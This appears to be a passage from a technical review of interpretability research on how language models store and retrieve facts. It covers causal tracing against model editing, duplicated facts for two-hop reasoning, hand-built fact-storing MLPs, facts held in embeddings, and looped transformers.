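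One result counts slightly against the idea that the early vector merely identifies the entity. Hochman and colleagues inserted vectors from along the paths into a prompt designed to make the model spell out the entity's name. At least one vector from the path produced the name for only 12.9% of primary paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. But a vector could identify Merkel to later layers even if it doesn't produce her name in a different prompt.

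Researchers could adapt the test for entity neurons by locking the name's vector and holding the MLP outputs at later positions to their values from the Gates run. The adapted test would need a similar control, but if the model still answered "German", the name's vector probably already contained the answer.

### The gap between tracing and editing

Hochman and colleagues use their paths to explain why causal tracing does not predict where editing works. If recalling a fact requires several transformations of the entity's vector, an edit could succeed by changing any one of them, even in a layer that does not store the fact.

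This can explain why edits succeed at layers where the fact isn't stored, but it also implies that edits should fail at layers no path depends on. Hase and colleagues found that ROME worked almost equally well at every GPT-J layer they tested except the last. Unless GPT-J depends on far more layers than Llama does, many of those edits were probably at unnecessary layers. The simpler explanation, that an edit overrides the original fact, fits this result better.

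Part of the gap may also come from the tracing. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that causal tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third wording. If the traced layer changes with the wording, it can hardly predict the best layer for an edit meant to hold for all wordings.

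The gap between tracing and editing isn't universal, either. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods in LLaDA and Dream, which generate text by filling in masked tokens. Across layers, the correlation between tracing scores and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, tracing scores fell after the early-to-middle layers while editing still worked well in later ones, which fits the same explanation.

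### Why training might produce two copies

A model may need to store the same fact twice to answer questions that chain two facts. To answer "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" in a single pass, it must identify Bob's mother and then look up her boss. It cannot return to a lower layer after identifying the mother, so the fact about her boss must be available in a higher one. To answer "Who is Bob's mother's mother?", it may need facts about mothers in both lower and higher layers.

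Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, tested this by measuring how much information small transformers can store. They trained models of 250,000 to 15 million parameters on invented people with 17 kinds of relationship and four other properties. Apart from the names, storing each fact once requires

N · (log₂|V₁| + log₂|V₂| + …) bits

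for N people, where |V₁|, |V₂| and so on are the numbers of possible values for each attribute. Storing every fact twice doubles this. Earlier work had found a limit of about two bits per parameter, and the models' performance on two-step questions fitted that limit best if they had learned each fact twice. When the models could write out the intermediate answer, the results suggested a single copy. The evidence is indirect, though. The researchers measured about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts, and their probes failed to find the intermediate answers.

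Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a related pattern in an 8-layer transformer they trained from scratch. The training data included some facts only on their own and others in two-step chains as well. The model could answer new chains if their second fact had appeared in chains during training, but always failed if that fact had appeared only on its own. For single facts, a linear map could predict the final vector almost perfectly from the vector at layer 5, so the upper layers were mostly converting an answer that the lower layers had already found.

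Ordinary training could produce the results of Hochman and colleagues in the same way. The model would learn most facts in its lower layers and gain a second, deeper route for facts that often appear as later steps in a chain. Nobody has tested this on the CounterFact prompts. If it is right, facts that often serve as a second step should have alternative paths more often than equally common facts that don't.

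Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tried to put facts into particular layers of Llama 3 8B. They fine-tuned the model on invented facts, training only layers 0 to 12 on the first fact of each two-fact chain and only layers 12 to 24 on the second. The model learned to answer questions about single facts, though less well than after ordinary fine-tuning. It still could not combine the facts without writing out the intermediate step, so placing them in the order the model needed them was not enough. However, the facts were not strictly confined to their assigned layers, because a further training stage updated every layer.

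### MLP layers built to hold facts

In a large pretrained model, the location of a fact has to be inferred. Researchers can avoid this by building a small model with a known store. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, treat a set of facts as a table that matches each key vector k to a value vector v. An MLP stores the table if, for every key, its output scores higher with the right value than with any wrong one:

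MLP(k) · v_right > MLP(k) · v_wrong

They directly calculated weights that satisfy this condition, and also trained MLPs to satisfy it. They then froze such an MLP, inserted it into a one-layer transformer and trained the rest of the model around it. In tests on invented sentences about books and their authors, they replaced the MLP with one holding entirely different facts. Without further training, the model gave the new facts with over 99% accuracy, and its loss on other tokens rose by at most about 3%.

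Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *MLPs are Hebbians* why storing the table is not quite enough. Attention mixes in other tokens, so the MLP receives a slightly distorted key, and the right value must therefore score clearly higher than the others. The number of parameters their MLPs need grows as F log F for F facts, which is the best possible rate. When they changed 10% of the facts by swapping the MLP, the edits scored 0.999 on a measure that combines edit success, rephrased prompts and unaffected facts, compared with 0.550 for the best existing editing method.

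These experiments show that one MLP layer can store a set of facts in a form that attention can use, and that a fact can be stored in a layer without belonging to a particular neuron. In the simplest construction by Garcia and colleagues, every fact contributes to the output weights of all the neurons. This is consistent with the finding that Nanda and colleagues could not trace athletes' sports to individual neurons.

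They do not show that ordinary training produces such a layer. To make the MLPs usable in their basic recall task, Dugan and colleagues removed the residual connections and fixed two of the attention matrices so that they pass vectors through unchanged. With one layer and no way around the MLP, the model had few other places to look up a fact, whereas Llama has many layers where it could do so. Garcia and colleagues also analyse only single-layer models and leave pretrained models to future work.

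### The same facts in the embeddings

Ravfogel and colleagues built the opposite case, a one-layer transformer that stores its facts in the embeddings. Each subject's embedding combines the vectors for all its answers, and the MLP selects the answer that matches the relation in the prompt. For N subjects and R relations, an embedding of 6R log N + 1 entries is enough, so its size grows only logarithmically with the number of subjects.

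The model learned this solution in training, without having it built in. With 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, a linear map could recover each answer from the subject's embedding almost perfectly. The researchers then froze the MLP, invented new facts and calculated new embeddings to match. The model answered many questions about the new facts with no retraining, so its MLP could not have been a lookup table of the old facts.

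When they froze the embeddings at random values instead, the model learned the facts in its other weights, but it needed vectors of at least 512 entries rather than 128 to store 16 relations. The same kind of network can therefore store facts in either its embeddings or its other weights, depending on which weights are trained.

In a real language model, if Merkel's name is split into several common tokens, their embeddings alone could not hold her mother tongue. Early layers could still assemble a similar combination of answers at the last token of the name, and later layers could then select from it. The probes of pretrained models recover answers better from middle and later layers than from the embeddings, which fits this account but is only correlational evidence.

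### Looped models and the moment a fact becomes readable

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times, with the same weights on every pass. This separates where a fact is stored from when it becomes readable. If a fact becomes readable only on the third pass, the weights that store it were also used on the first.

Zhang and colleagues removed the need for a second copy by sharing weights between the top four and bottom four layers of their transformer, which made a fact learned once available at both depths. This model could answer the chains that the version without shared weights had failed.

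Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, trained models with an 11-layer block that runs four or eight times. The training data were invented biographies of 20,000, 50,000 or 100,000 people. After each loop t, a trained readout tried to predict attributes such as the birth city, and the researchers measured

M(t) = H₀ − loss(t)

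in bits. Here H₀ is the information needed to specify the value, or 7.64 bits for one of 200 cities. A score of zero is no better than guessing, and a score of H₀ means perfect prediction.

The facts became readable later when there were more people to memorise. In the four-loop models, the average score reached 95% of its final level after 50% of the loops for 20,000 people, 74% for 50,000 and 94% for 100,000, although the final scores were almost identical. In comparable models with 44 or 88 separate layers of the same width, the facts became readable later still, and the score reached half its final level only after 81% to 88% of the depth. These readouts were taken at the position that predicts the answer, not at the name, so they do not conflict with the finding that processing ends early in Llama.

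The delay also depended on the training objective. The main models were trained only on the output of the last loop. In matching models trained on the output of every loop, with a separate readout for each, the facts were almost fully readable after the first loop in all eight configurations. The final scores of the two versions differed by less than 0.011 bits.

Even when the readout works well, the fact that an answer first becomes readable in a late layer is therefore poor evidence that it is stored there. The experiments on looped models do not show which of the 11 layers in the block holds a given fact, and Massoli and colleagues have not yet tested whether the same timing occurs in models trained on natural text.
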